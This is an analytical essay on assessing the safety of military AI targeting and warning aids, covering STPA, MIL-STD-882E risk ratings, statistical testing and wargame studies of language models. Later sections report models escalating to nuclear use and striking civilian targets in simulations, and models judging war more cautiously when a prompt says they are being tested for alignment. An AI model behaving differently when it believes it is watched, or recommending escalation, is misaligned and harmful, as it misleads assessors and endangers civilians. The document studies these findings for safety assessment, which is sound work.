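STPA covers only the losses that a team lists and the connections it draws. Leveson and Thomas describe their four types of unsafe control action as provably complete, but a team can still miss contexts or causes. Teams also usually draw the official arrangement, so a ministry's diagram would be very unlikely to include something like the Signal chat in which US officials discussed an attack in Yemen. Because the diagram shows who informs whom, it would not normally show physical closeness either, such as two data centres standing on the same flood plain.

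Explaining the causes is the step that depends most on the team's imagination. *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (Thomas, 2024) presents a newer way to build loss scenarios, which practitioners had by then tested for eight years. Even a well-built scenario cannot show whether a particular model has the fault. The analysis can establish that mistaking an exercise for an attack would be dangerous, but someone has to run the model on past exercises to learn whether it makes that mistake. STPA also does not estimate how often a scenario will occur.

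Hazards in warning systems are harder to detect than those most engineers face, because nobody can directly measure whether a neighbour intends to attack. An air traffic controller can measure the distance between two aircraft and see whether it is too small, but a head of government may not know that the state has entered H1 or H2 until the crisis is over. Deeks also warns that two AI systems might interact in unintended ways, and suggests testing allies' systems against each other. An adversary won't share its warning software for such a test, so the team would have to guess how the other side's system would respond to the alert in entry 4.

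Leveson argued in 2019 that nobody could show AI software to be trustworthy, then or in the foreseeable future, even with the new methods of analysis, and that nuclear command systems should therefore exclude it. Models have become far more capable since, but higher average accuracy doesn't provide the assurance she found lacking. How much her ban would cover depends on what counts as nuclear command. If it includes only the launch order and the equipment that transmits it, analysts could still use AI to interpret satellite images. If it also includes the intelligence behind a warning, as Zala's argument implies, the ban would cover the whole imagined system.

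## Rating the risk

After logging hazards, a programme must decide which to deal with first and who may accept the risks that remain. US defence programmes do this with the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012), which covers all kinds of equipment, including software. They rate each hazard by its severity and probability. They also rate each piece of software by how much control it has, which determines how thoroughly they must examine it.

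The 2012 edition, MIL-STD-882E, still seems to be current. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) describes a September 2023 amendment that added civilian harm to the standard's aims and definitions, but it lists no change to the rating tables. *MIL-STD-882E* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024) reported that Pentagon specialists had found 62 gaps in the standard and that a new edition was possible. *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (Department of the Air Force, 2026), a set of local safety rules issued in May, still cites 882E.

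### Severity, probability and the matrix

The standard has four severity categories. A hazard is Catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. It is Critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital or cause a loss of at least $1 million. It is Marginal if it could make someone miss a day's work, and Negligible if it could cause only lesser harm. A hazard can also fall into the upper categories if it could seriously damage the environment.

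Probability has five main levels, and the matrix combines them with severity to give a risk level. The percentages below come from an optional appendix.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (10% or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1% to 10%) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.1% to 1%) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
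| Remote (one in a million to 0.1%) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (under one in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A further level, Eliminated, is for hazards that can no longer occur. No amount of training or warning can move a hazard there.

The risk level determines who may accept the risk. Under Pentagon acquisition policy, the armed service's most senior acquisition official accepts High risks. A program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, accepts Serious ones, and the manager of the individual programme accepts the rest. A representative of the system's users must agree before anyone accepts a High or Serious risk, but civilians who live where the system will operate have no representative.

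The standard's definitions suit accidents better than bad decisions. The team rates the severity and probability of a mishap, which the standard defines as an event that causes *unintentional* death, injury or damage. If a government deliberately goes to war because of a false warning, it intends many of the deaths that follow, so a literal reader might not count the war as a mishap. The 2023 amendment helps with targeting because it defines civilian harm to include civilian deaths from military operations, but it doesn't help with an unnecessary war, in which most of the dead may be soldiers. A team assessing a warning system would have to adapt the definitions, which the standard permits with formal approval.

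### One targeting aid in the matrix

Suppose an aid recommends vehicles as targets, and the hazard is that it mistakes a civilian lorry for a missile launcher. People could die, so the severity is Catastrophic. Suppose also that one recommendation in 1,000 contains this mistake and that careful reviewers accept a fifth of those. Two recommendations in 10,000 then lead to a wrong strike, which is a Remote probability. Catastrophic severity and Remote probability together make the risk Serious.

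If haste leads reviewers to accept four-fifths of the mistakes, the rate rises to eight in 10,000, which the matrix still rates as Remote and Serious. Over 13,000 recommendations, the number of targets US forces struck in 38 days in Iran, careful reviewers would let through about three wrong strikes and hurried reviewers about ten.

The rating changes if the team counts campaigns instead of recommendations. Even with careful reviewers, the chance of at least one wrong strike in such a campaign is over 90 percent, which makes the hazard Frequent and the risk High. The appendix allows many units, including missile firings, flight hours and years of service. Programmes must write down the definition they use, so an outsider can at least see whether someone chose the unit that gave a lower risk rating. For an aid that makes hundreds of recommendations a day, the campaign is the better unit, because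 a commander is accountable for the whole campaign.

### Software control categories

Engineers can estimate how often a pump will fail from the record of similar pumps. Software has no comparable record, since most of it is written for one application, so the standard replaces probability with the degree of control that the software has. There are five categories:

1. **Autonomous** software controls hardware, and nobody has a dependable chance to intervene before harm occurs.
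2. **Semi-autonomous** software controls hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard to act. The category also includes displays that require an operator to take a set action at once.
3. **Redundant fault tolerant** software issues commands that someone else must complete, or supplies safety-critical information for critical decisions. In both cases several independent safeguards must cover each hazard.
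4. **Influential** software supplies "safety-related" information that an operator uses to make decisions, but no operator has to act on it to avoid a mishap.
5. Software with **no safety impact** does none of these things.

The category and severity together give a criticality index from 1 to 5, which sets the "level of rigour", meaning the analysis and testing that the programme must carry out. If the programme leaves that work unfinished, it must record a risk, whose size also depends on the index. The table shows the results for the targeting aid under three descriptions, all with Catastrophic severity.

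| Description of the aid | Category | Index | What the programme must analyse, besides in-depth safety testing | Risk recorded if the work is unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It informs an officer, who decides | 4 | 3 | Requirements and architecture | Medium |
| It supplies safety-critical information, and several independent checks can catch its errors | 3 | 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | Serious |
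| Users approve nearly everything, so it has almost the effect of an autonomous system | 1 or 2 | 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | High |

A contractor would naturally choose the first description, because a person approves every strike and "influential" sounds like a description of advice. The programme then has less to analyse, and the programme manager can accept the risk of unfinished work without asking anyone more senior. If the team also convinced itself that the worst outcome was only Critical, the index would fall to 4 and the programme would only have to do safety-specific testing.

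On a strict reading, the first description is wrong, because the standard applies "safety-related" only to Marginal or Negligible harm and calls information that could lead to a death "safety-critical". However, the matrix includes a box for software that is both Influential and Catastrophic, which a contractor could cite in reply. Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021) take the strict view in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*. They regard category 3 as the safest possible classification when safety-critical information could contribute to a catastrophe.

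Category 3 still requires several independent safeguards, and an analyst and an officer who look at the same satellite image are hardly independent. If they approve almost every wrong recommendation, they provide almost no protection. But the standard has no category for this situation, because its definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous software mostly concern control over hardware, and the aid only displays text. A ministry would need its own rule for such cases, and the standard's guidance allows tailored tables as long as they require at least as much rigour as the originals.

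Such a rule should rely on how many of the aid's wrong recommendations reviewers stop, not on their overall approval rate. If an aid is right 99.9 percent of the time, good reviewers will rightly approve nearly everything. A sensible default would be to treat an aid that can lead to deaths as category 2 until the programme has measured how many errors reviewers catch, and to lower the rating only if they catch most of them. Warning software may belong in category 2 anyway, if a leader has to respond within minutes by following a prepared plan.

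However, Nagy and colleagues, writing about US Navy systems, think the rigorous work required at index 1 would probably be impossible to complete for a machine-learning function. Analysts can check ordinary code condition by condition, but a neural network's behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers that they cannot read in the same way. Nagy and colleagues therefore recommend making the AI less critical by reducing either the harm it could cause or the control it has. They also ask developers to document whether a person or conventional software could provide "checks and balances". This is good advice if the checks work, but a programme that merely adds an approval button gets a lower index for the same danger. If nobody can do the required analysis, the programme should record the risk as High, and a senior official must then accept or refuse it.

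The US Army has recognised part of the problem. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) reports that current safety requirements probably don't suit AI, and that the Army's Aviation and Missile Command has begun revising its criteria for severity and software control. The command has so far assessed the risk from equipment separately from the risk from how people operate it, and now wants to combine the two. For decision aids, combining them may matter more than any new category, because someone who studies only the software can't see whether users check its output.

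### What the matrix hides

The top severity category starts at one death and has no upper limit. A warning system with a one-in-two-million chance of causing a nuclear war that would kill 100 million people is rated Catastrophic and Improbable, so its risk is Medium and a programme manager could accept it. A targeting aid with a one-in-500 chance of killing one person is rated Catastrophic and Occasional, so its risk is High. Multiplying probability by deaths gives 50 for the warning system and 0.002 for the targeting aid, so the matrix gives the lower risk rating to the system that is 25,000 times worse on this measure.

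In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that such reversals are a general weakness of the method. When the worst outcomes are also the rarest, as in decisions to resort to force, a matrix can do worse than ranking risks at random.

The probability levels are also uneven. Most cover a tenfold range, but Remote covers a thousandfold range. According to slides from the NDIA, a US defence industry association, a committee chose the figures and skipped from one in a thousand to one in a million because it had too few levels. The one-in-a-million figure came from work on munitions, where it seemed unattainable.

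A team can also lower a rating by dividing a hazard into smaller ones. Suppose a system could mistake an exercise for an attack in ten ways, each with a probability of 0.05 percent. Rated separately, each would have a Remote probability and a Serious risk. The probability that at least one occurs is about 0.5 percent, so the combined hazard would have an Occasional probability and a High risk.

Defenders of risk matrices usually say that they are quick, that engineers and generals can both read them, and that they leave a record. These advantages matter in a ministry with dozens of systems to sort. Several of the faults are also easy to fix. A ministry could add severity categories for mass casualties, war and nuclear war, write the estimated figures beside each rating, and rate the total risk of each type of loss as well as each separate hazard. But these fixes depend on someone being able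 to supply a believable probability.

### Estimating what nobody can count

A team can count a targeting aid's errors, but it has to ask experts to rate the risk of a system that advises on going to war. Where programmes lack figures, the standard uses descriptions such as "unlikely, but possible". People interpret such phrases very differently. In 1951 US intelligence analysts agreed to write that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

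Asking experts for numbers exposes this kind of disagreement but creates other problems. They tend to be overconfident, so the ranges they are 90 percent sure of often contain the true value much less than 90 percent of the time. They also stay too close to the first number they hear, and in a military meeting that number may come from the most senior officer present.

Structured elicitation is designed to limit these effects. Each expert privately gives a best estimate and the lowest and highest plausible values. The experts then see one another's figures and reasons without names, discuss the differences, and privately revise their answers, which are then combined. In a version Roger Cooke developed, the experts also answer test questions whose answers the organisers know, and the estimates of those who do better count for more in the result.

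For the imagined warning software, the experts might put the yearly chance of a needless alert somewhere between one in 5,000 and one in 50. If an alert could lead to deaths, this range spans the Serious and High ratings. A single best estimate of one in 1,500 would have rated the risk as Serious and hidden the experts' disagreement. It is more cautious to treat the risk as High until better evidence narrows the range, because a more senior person then makes the decision.

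An expert's range can still be wrong, even if the expert did well on Cooke's test questions. Those questions might ask how many missile exercises the neighbour held last year, and knowing the answer may give an expert no special insight into how a frightened cabinet would behave. Breaking the problem into parts and multiplying the estimates is no more reliable if one cause, such as a crisis that rushes everyone, can make several safeguards fail together.

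Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, suggest recording how good the evidence is alongside severity and probability. They judge the evidence by whether relevant data exist, whether the assumptions hold, how well people understand the process, and whether experts agree. They designed this for weapons that select targets themselves, but it suits decision aids at least as well. "Remote, based on 40,000 logged recommendations" and "Remote, based on the opinion of five people" would get the same rating in the standard's matrix, and a minister ought to know which kind of evidence supports the rating.

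### Compared with what?

The matrix rates the harm a system might cause, but not the harm it might prevent. Armed forces that reject a system still have to choose targets and interpret warnings, and they make mistakes doing so. In 1999, for example, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade without any AI involvement.

AI could plausibly help commanders judge better. Sjøgren interviewed 30 current and former NATO commanders and senior staff officers for a study published in 2022, and concluded that they make key planning decisions by professional judgement, discretion and intuition. Intuition can be very good in people who have practised a task many times and learned from the results, but few leaders have had much practice at deciding whether to go to war. Intuition also has known weaknesses, such as a tendency to look for evidence that confirms existing beliefs. Without recommending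 force, an AI aid could search for evidence against the favoured explanation, find similar cases that nobody in the room remembers, or let commanders rehearse hundreds of simulated crises.

Ashley Deeks argues that states should hesitate to deploy systems that are no more accurate than people. Such a system brings new dangers without an obvious gain, since an adversary may deceive it in ways that would not fool a person, and its users may be unable to tell why it went wrong. Deeks also says the law requires a government to act reasonably, and a government would find it hard to show that it had done so if it had relied on a tool it had no reason to think better than its own analysts.

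Software that is only as accurate as people can still be useful if it makes different mistakes. Suppose an analyst and an aid each classify vehicles as military or civilian, each gets 10 percent wrong, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree about 18 percent of the vehicles, which the unit can re-examine, and both will be wrong about only 1 percent. This benefit disappears if the analyst sees the aid's answer first and copies it, or if both rely on the same outdated record. Deeks's rule is therefore a sound default for software that replaces a judgement, but too strict for software that provides a second opinion.

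The more useful comparison is between people working with the aid and the same people working without it, in the same conditions. It also has to separate types of error. Many people would reject an aid that halved the number of missed launchers but doubled the number of civilian lorries struck, even if its overall accuracy was better. This comparison usually can't be made for decisions to go to war, because such decisions are rare and nobody can be sure what would have happened if the government had chosen differently.

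### Khlaaf and Myers West on risk thresholds

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, reject human performance as a standard altogether. They argue that AI fails in ways that are unlike human failures and hard to predict, so it should be treated like reactors and other dangerous technology, which engineers hold to limits that don't depend on how well a person would do the job. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry.

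They mainly object that AI developers have replaced those limits with weaker ones. A risk threshold is the level of risk above which someone must act. On how to set one, Khlaaf and Myers West follow Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who thought that in a democracy engineers should supply the figures and the public's representatives should decide what is tolerable. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life. Once a society has a threshold, engineers can build a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a particular system meets the threshold in a particular use.

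AI companies use the same words differently, according to Khlaaf and Myers West. The companies' frameworks include aims such as not causing "large-scale catastrophe", but don't define catastrophe or attach a number to it. The companies test a model's general abilities, although nobody would certify a "generic" vehicle as airworthy without knowing what kind of vehicle it was. Khlaaf and Myers West say that the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which was supposed to create a way to evaluate generative AI for defence, also chose to test capabilities instead of applying traditional safety methods.

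As an example of a real threshold, they cite safety integrity levels, which limit how often a safety function may fail when it is needed. Level 1 allows failure in 1 to 10 percent of cases, and level 4 in no more than 0.01 percent. By the Israeli officers' account, about one name in ten on Lavender's list was wrong, which would put it at the least reliable end of level 1. The comparison is rough because these levels apply to protective functions, such as an emergency shutdown, and producing a list of suspects is not a protective function.

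The argument is weakest in its account of defence standards. MIL-STD-882E defines acceptable risk as whatever the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation", so it sets no fixed limit, and a senior official can accept a High risk and still comply. The standard usefully makes a named person answer for that choice, but it doesn't set the strict threshold on which the critique depends. Stricter limits exist elsewhere. In 1968 the Pentagon official Carl Walske required that the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation in normal conditions be below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. But that limit came from an official's memorandum, not from the kind of public deliberation that Khlaaf and Myers West describe.

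Khlaaf and Myers West also treat research on whether AI systems pursue unintended goals as largely speculative. By contrast, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that this problem, known as misalignment, poses risks beyond ordinary unreliability, can arise in training without any adversary, and may get worse as systems become more capable (CNAS, 2026). Traditional failure rates would not necessarily reveal it. Khlaaf and Myers West's claim that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data is out of date, since current models solve research problems that no one had solved before. That is still poor evidence of how they will perform against an enemy who is hiding, because an enemy's intentions, unlike a proof, usually can't be checked.

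Judging an aid without comparing it with unaided people can also lead to worse decisions. In the earlier illustration, analysts working alone made 80 wrong decisions in 1,000 cases, and careful users of an aid made 48. A ministry that allowed at most 40 wrong decisions per 1,000 cases, but applied that limit only to the aid, would reject it and continue with analysts who made 80. Requiring only that an aid do better than unaided people on average would also be a mistake, because an aid could pass that test by preventing many small errors while adding a slight chance of starting a war.

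A ministry should therefore require both that the aid improve on decisions made without it and that its worst possible effects stay below a fixed limit. Khlaaf and Myers West are right that the ministry can't take this limit from an AI company, since no developer's framework specifies how many wrong strikes are tolerable. The ministry can gather evidence on both requirements for a targeting aid, but it can hardly measure the improvement from a warning system, and no plausible amount of experience would confirm that such a system stays below a limit of one in a million. It can still restrict how the system is used, for example by letting a warning prompt a search for more evidence but not justify a strike by itself.

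## Testing the model and the people who use it

Assessors need evidence of how often things go wrong to support their hazard logs and risk ratings. Developers can measure a model's performance on examples they kept out of its training, and testers can then change the conditions or try to deceive it. Trials with operators show what people do with its outputs, and exercises add commanders, communications and other units. A targeting aid needs all of these tests, because each can miss faults that another would catch. For a system that advises on going to war, even all of these tests together don't settle whether its advice is sound.

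### From held-out data to exercises

Held-out data are examples that developers set aside before training. If they have 10,000 labelled pictures of vehicles, they might train the model on 8,000 and test it on the other 2,000. The result shows whether the model learned something general or only memorised its examples, and whether it is right in about 85 percent of the cases that it scores at 0.85. The test overstates the model's accuracy if the two sets are too alike, for instance because both contain frames of the same lorry from one drone flight. Held-out pictures also come from the same places and months as the training pictures, so testing on them reveals little about how well the model would work in a war a year later.

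Small differences in the data can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Image-recognition models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs than on the original test set.

Testers can make conditions harder with dust, a different camera, delayed data or a new region. They can also ask people to fool the model. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes a US trial in which engineers spent six days training a robot to detect Marines, then challenged eight Marines to reach it unseen. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The robot detected none of them. Such a test reveals only the weaknesses the testers think of, and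 an enemy has more time and better reasons to think of others.

Operator trials measure how many wrong decisions people make with and without the aid. A good aid produces few wrong outputs, so testers have to plant some. If they plant too many, the operators become unusually suspicious. If testers plant one error in every 100 outputs and operators accept about 20 percent of them, estimating that rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 60 planted errors, and so about 6,000 outputs. At 340 outputs a day, the trial lasts nearly 18 days. A one-afternoon trial can show whether operators understand the screen, but not how carefully they check the aid after weeks without a visible mistake.

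An operational exercise tests the whole chain from sensor to order. It can reveal problems that no test of the model would show, such as an analyst's correction going into a database that planners never open. But exercises are expensive, so a force may hold only one or two a year, and the people playing the enemy usually follow a script. Exercises can also be dangerous when they involve warning systems. On 9 November 1979, data from a training scenario reached the live displays of NORAD, the US and Canadian air defence command, and appeared to show a large Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing, but some interceptors had already taken off.

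### What a clean record proves

An aid with a true error rate of 1 percent has about a 5 percent chance of making no mistakes in 300 trials, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If an aid makes no mistakes in 300 trials, statisticians therefore call 1 percent the 95 percent upper bound on its error rate. For *n* trials without a mistake, the bound *p* solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

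The table applies the rule to a campaign of 13,000 targets, like the one in Iran.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors in 1,000 targets at that rate | Errors in 13,000 targets at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100 | 1,300 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 | 130 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 13 |
| 3,000,000 | One in a million | 0.001 | 0.013 |

The true error rate may be far below the upper bound, but there are too few trials to show it. One error in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6 percent. If developers then fix that error and repeat the same 300 trials, a run without errors is not fresh evidence, because they have already seen the answers.

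The rule assumes that the trials are independent. Three hundred frames of the same ten lorries are closer to ten independent trials than to 300, and ten trials without an error are compatible with an error rate as high as 26 percent.

The calculation also assumes that the trials represent the conditions of use, which is harder to ensure. Suppose 285 of the 300 trials took place in open desert and 15 in a city, and that the aid never errs in the desert but mislabels 10 percent of vehicles in a city. All 15 city trials would still show no errors about one time in five, and the ministry would then believe that the error rate was at most 1 percent. If 80 percent of the targets in the next war were in cities, the actual error rate would be 8 percent. The upper bound for that war, based on only 15 relevant trials, is about 14.5 percent.

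Test sets can also mislead when the objects an aid is meant to detect are more common in them than in the field. Suppose an aid detects 99 percent of missile launchers and mistakes 1 percent of lorries for launchers. In a test with equal numbers of each, 99 percent of the vehicles it labels "launcher" really are launchers. On a road where only one vehicle in 100 is a launcher, the same error rates mean that half the vehicles labelled "launcher" are lorries. An officer who has seen only the test result will trust the label far too much.

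Random trials, however many are run, can't set an upper limit on how often a model will err under attack, because an opponent searches for inputs that the model gets wrong and can reuse any that work.

### Language models in simulated wars

Testers can usually check whether a system identified a vehicle correctly, but advice in a crisis has no known correct answer to check against. Researchers therefore place language models in invented crises and record what they choose. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simulation that several later studies copied. Eight copies of one model each led an invented country for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the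 usual safety training. All five escalated in some form, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now obsolete, and Rivera and colleagues warned that the way they worded the prompts had probably affected the results.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, adapted this design to targeting. Six copies of a model each played an unnamed country in an air war of 14 turns, taking up to three actions a turn from a list of 30. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, divided equally among settings in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. "Dual-use" targets, such as railway stations and power plants, serve both civilians and armed forces.

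| Model | Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | Average civilian-target strikes per simulation | Average dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use target an estimated death toll, based on past attacks. The average estimated toll per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a test of only a few turns would have missed some of the danger. The region made little difference to how often the models hit civilian targets.

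These percentages are shares of whole simulations, each of which allowed up to 252 actions. As a share of that maximum, strikes on civilian targets came to about 0.4 percent for Gemini and 1.4 percent for Llama. Both measures are legitimate, but they leave very different impressions. The sample is also small. Gemini struck a civilian target in 5 of 30 simulations, which is compatible with a true rate of about 6 to 35 percent.

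The list of actions probably affected the results too. Half of the 30 options were strikes, and five of those were on clearly civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. Drinkall acknowledges that so many strike options may have encouraged aggression. The benchmark tests whether a model will attack something labelled as a hospital, so a model with a perfect score could still have recommended striking the school in Minab, which was labelled as a military site.

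Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied decisions closer to the resort to force. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent). The exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. Three games ended in all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation and the program's random "accident" rule raised it.

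GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and won none of them. In games with a fixed final turn, it used them every time and won 75 percent. Payne concludes that a model which seems restrained in one time frame may be dangerous in another, so testers should vary the time frame as well as the scenario. However, the games with deadlines also had different storylines, and Payne accepts that the experiment can't fully separate the two effects.

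The headline figure of 95 percent is weaker evidence about the models than it seems, because the rules rewarded escalation. After each turn the program gave territory to whichever side had chosen the more escalatory action, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a big enough lead in territory won the game. None of the models chose any of the eight concessions on offer. Payne suggests that training may have made concessions hard for them, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that conceding lost territory unless the opponent conceded at least as much. Real leaders sometimes gain from a concession, as both sides did in the Cuban missile crisis, and a game without that possibility can't show whether a model would recognise when a concession would help.

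Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, replaced games with multiple-choice questions and used real countries. They work at CSIS and at Scale AI, a company that builds planning software for the US military. They asked eight models 9,514 questions five times each, with the options in random order. In questions about escalation, the share of answers that were a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers. The average share was 31 percent when the model advised North Korea and 10 percent when it advised the United States. Some of that gap may reflect the countries' real policies.

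The models often gave different answers when the same question was repeated. All five answers matched for only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and for 24 percent the five included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An adviser who asked only once would not see this variation. A fielded aid could run the same question several times and show the range of answers, which would at least warn the user when the answer was unstable. Consistent answers would not prove that the advice was good, though. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

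The roughly 380,000 answers come from only 151 scenarios, and Jensen and colleagues rightly treat the scenario as the unit of analysis. Claude never chose nuclear use in the 76 escalation scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a fair sample of real crises, the result would be compatible with Claude choosing nuclear use in up to about 4 percent of such crises.

### How far the simulations carry over

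A simulated leader does not closely resemble a fielded decision aid. The aid has its own instructions, documents and software tools, and it usually summarises evidence or ranks options for a person who then decides. Jensen and colleagues say that any system configured this way may behave differently from the underlying model and needs its own tests.

Simple changes to a model's settings or prompt can greatly change the results. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the 2024 simulation with a small model, Mistral 7B, in the scenario that began without a conflict. Lowering the model's "temperature", which controls randomness in its answers, from 1 to almost zero cut the average escalation score by 48 percent. Asking the model to consider de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 percent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that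 calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

Their result shows that nobody should treat a high escalation score as a fixed property of a model, but it doesn't show that instructing a model to favour de-escalation is safe. They tested one model, ten times per setting, and the simulation did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. A decision aid with standing instructions to favour de-escalation might also play down a real attack, which would be as bad as a needless war.

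A model's answer can also depend on how the question is worded. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game about a fictional resource called "oranium". Jensen and colleagues report that the study also found some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. An assessor who records a refusal therefore knows how the model responds to that wording, but a staff officer may word the question differently.

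Models may also behave differently when a prompt suggests they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to start a war. The 32 scenarios varied the chance of success, domestic support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost. Half of the 12,800 prompts began with the extra sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values." Adding this sentence lowered every model's score and reduced the average from 20.7 to 7.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 26.8 to almost zero.

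The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. The chance of success had the largest effect for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, while civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 with it. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support. The weight they gave to civilian deaths did not clearly increase overall.

Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone. The experiment can't separate the effect of the word "tested" from that of the words "human values", so the models may have reacted to a hint about the desired answer. Either way, telling an aid the purpose of an assessment could make it look much more cautious than it will be in use. Assessors should run the same cases with and without such cues, preferably in the format of the unit's ordinary work.

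*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) states that no method can yet verify whether an advanced model's decisions would cause catastrophic escalation in military use. The evidence supports this. The simulations can expose a bad tendency and show which settings bring it out, so a ministry has good reason to test every configuration it buys. But they don't provide a failure rate for use in a risk matrix.

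### Finding the speed at which control fails

A person who approves a recommendation in three seconds is formally in control, but may not have had time to exercise that control. In a brief in Erskine's collection, Neil Renic of the University of Copenhagen proposes looking for "suffocation points", where people in the decision chain can no longer exercise meaningful control. For Renic, control includes both the ability to override the system and the inclination to reason about whether the use of force is right. Researchers would put decision-makers in virtual reality, vary the speed of events and observe how the quality of their decisions changes. They could also vary the display to find out which designs help users keep control and which teach them bad habits.

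The brief reports no results. In one possible design, officials would receive a warning of an attack and have 60, 30, 15, 5 or 2 minutes to respond. The file would contain a planted contradiction, such as a satellite image older than the report it seems to confirm. Researchers would count how many officials found it, asked for another source or proposed an innocent explanation. If 80 percent found the contradiction when given an hour and 50 percent when given five minutes, about 40 people per time limit would usually be enough to detect the difference, or about 200 people for all five. No government has 200 people who decide on war, so most participants would have to be staff officers or former officials.

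Performance might decline steadily rather than drop at a clear point, and a ministry would then have to decide how much of a decline to accept. The limit would also vary with fatigue, experience and the display. Nobody in a virtual-reality test believes that a mistake will kill people. Willingness to object is harder to measure than ability, because an official may notice the contradiction, have time to object and still not want to. An approximate limit would still be useful. If most experienced officials miss an obvious contradiction when they have five minutes, a ministry can't honestly cite their approval as a safeguard in a five-minute procedure.

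Renic also argues for deliberate slack in the process, because a system designed for maximum efficiency is brittle when conditions change. Payne's results add a reason to test people and software together at each speed, since a deadline might make the advice more aggressive just when the user has the least time to question it. This is only a possibility, because the deadline in Payne's games was a final turn, after which the side that was behind lost, and it did not limit the models' reasoning time.

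### Systems that nobody can test in advance

Assaad and Williams doubt that anyone can realistically test a resort-to-force system before a government relies on it, because a crisis would be the first real test of its predictions. They also point out that users can learn how far to trust a system only if trainers can describe the situations in which it will be used, and trainers are unlikely to be able to do that for decisions on going to war.

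Past crises make weak tests because there are few of them and the records are often incomplete. A language model's training data also usually includes how they ended, so a model asked about Soviet missiles in Cuba may reproduce the American blockade instead of working out what to do. Invented crises avoid this problem, but their writers have to decide what the adversary really intends, and a system can then score well by matching the writers' assumptions.

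The objection applies less to tests of a system's parts. A team can run the sensor models on last year's foreign exercises, send the same report through two channels to see whether the threat analysis counts it twice, and delay half of the satellite images. A ministry can reject a system that fails these tests as unfit for use, but it cannot declare a system safe for passing them, because the system may still misread a real crisis.

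The burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to add an untested AI system to a decision that people already find hard to get right. Supporters of such systems might reply that nobody has tested the cabinet in a nuclear crisis either. It's true that cabinets are untested in this way and that unaided leaders have made terrible mistakes, but the software, unlike a government, is something a state can do without.

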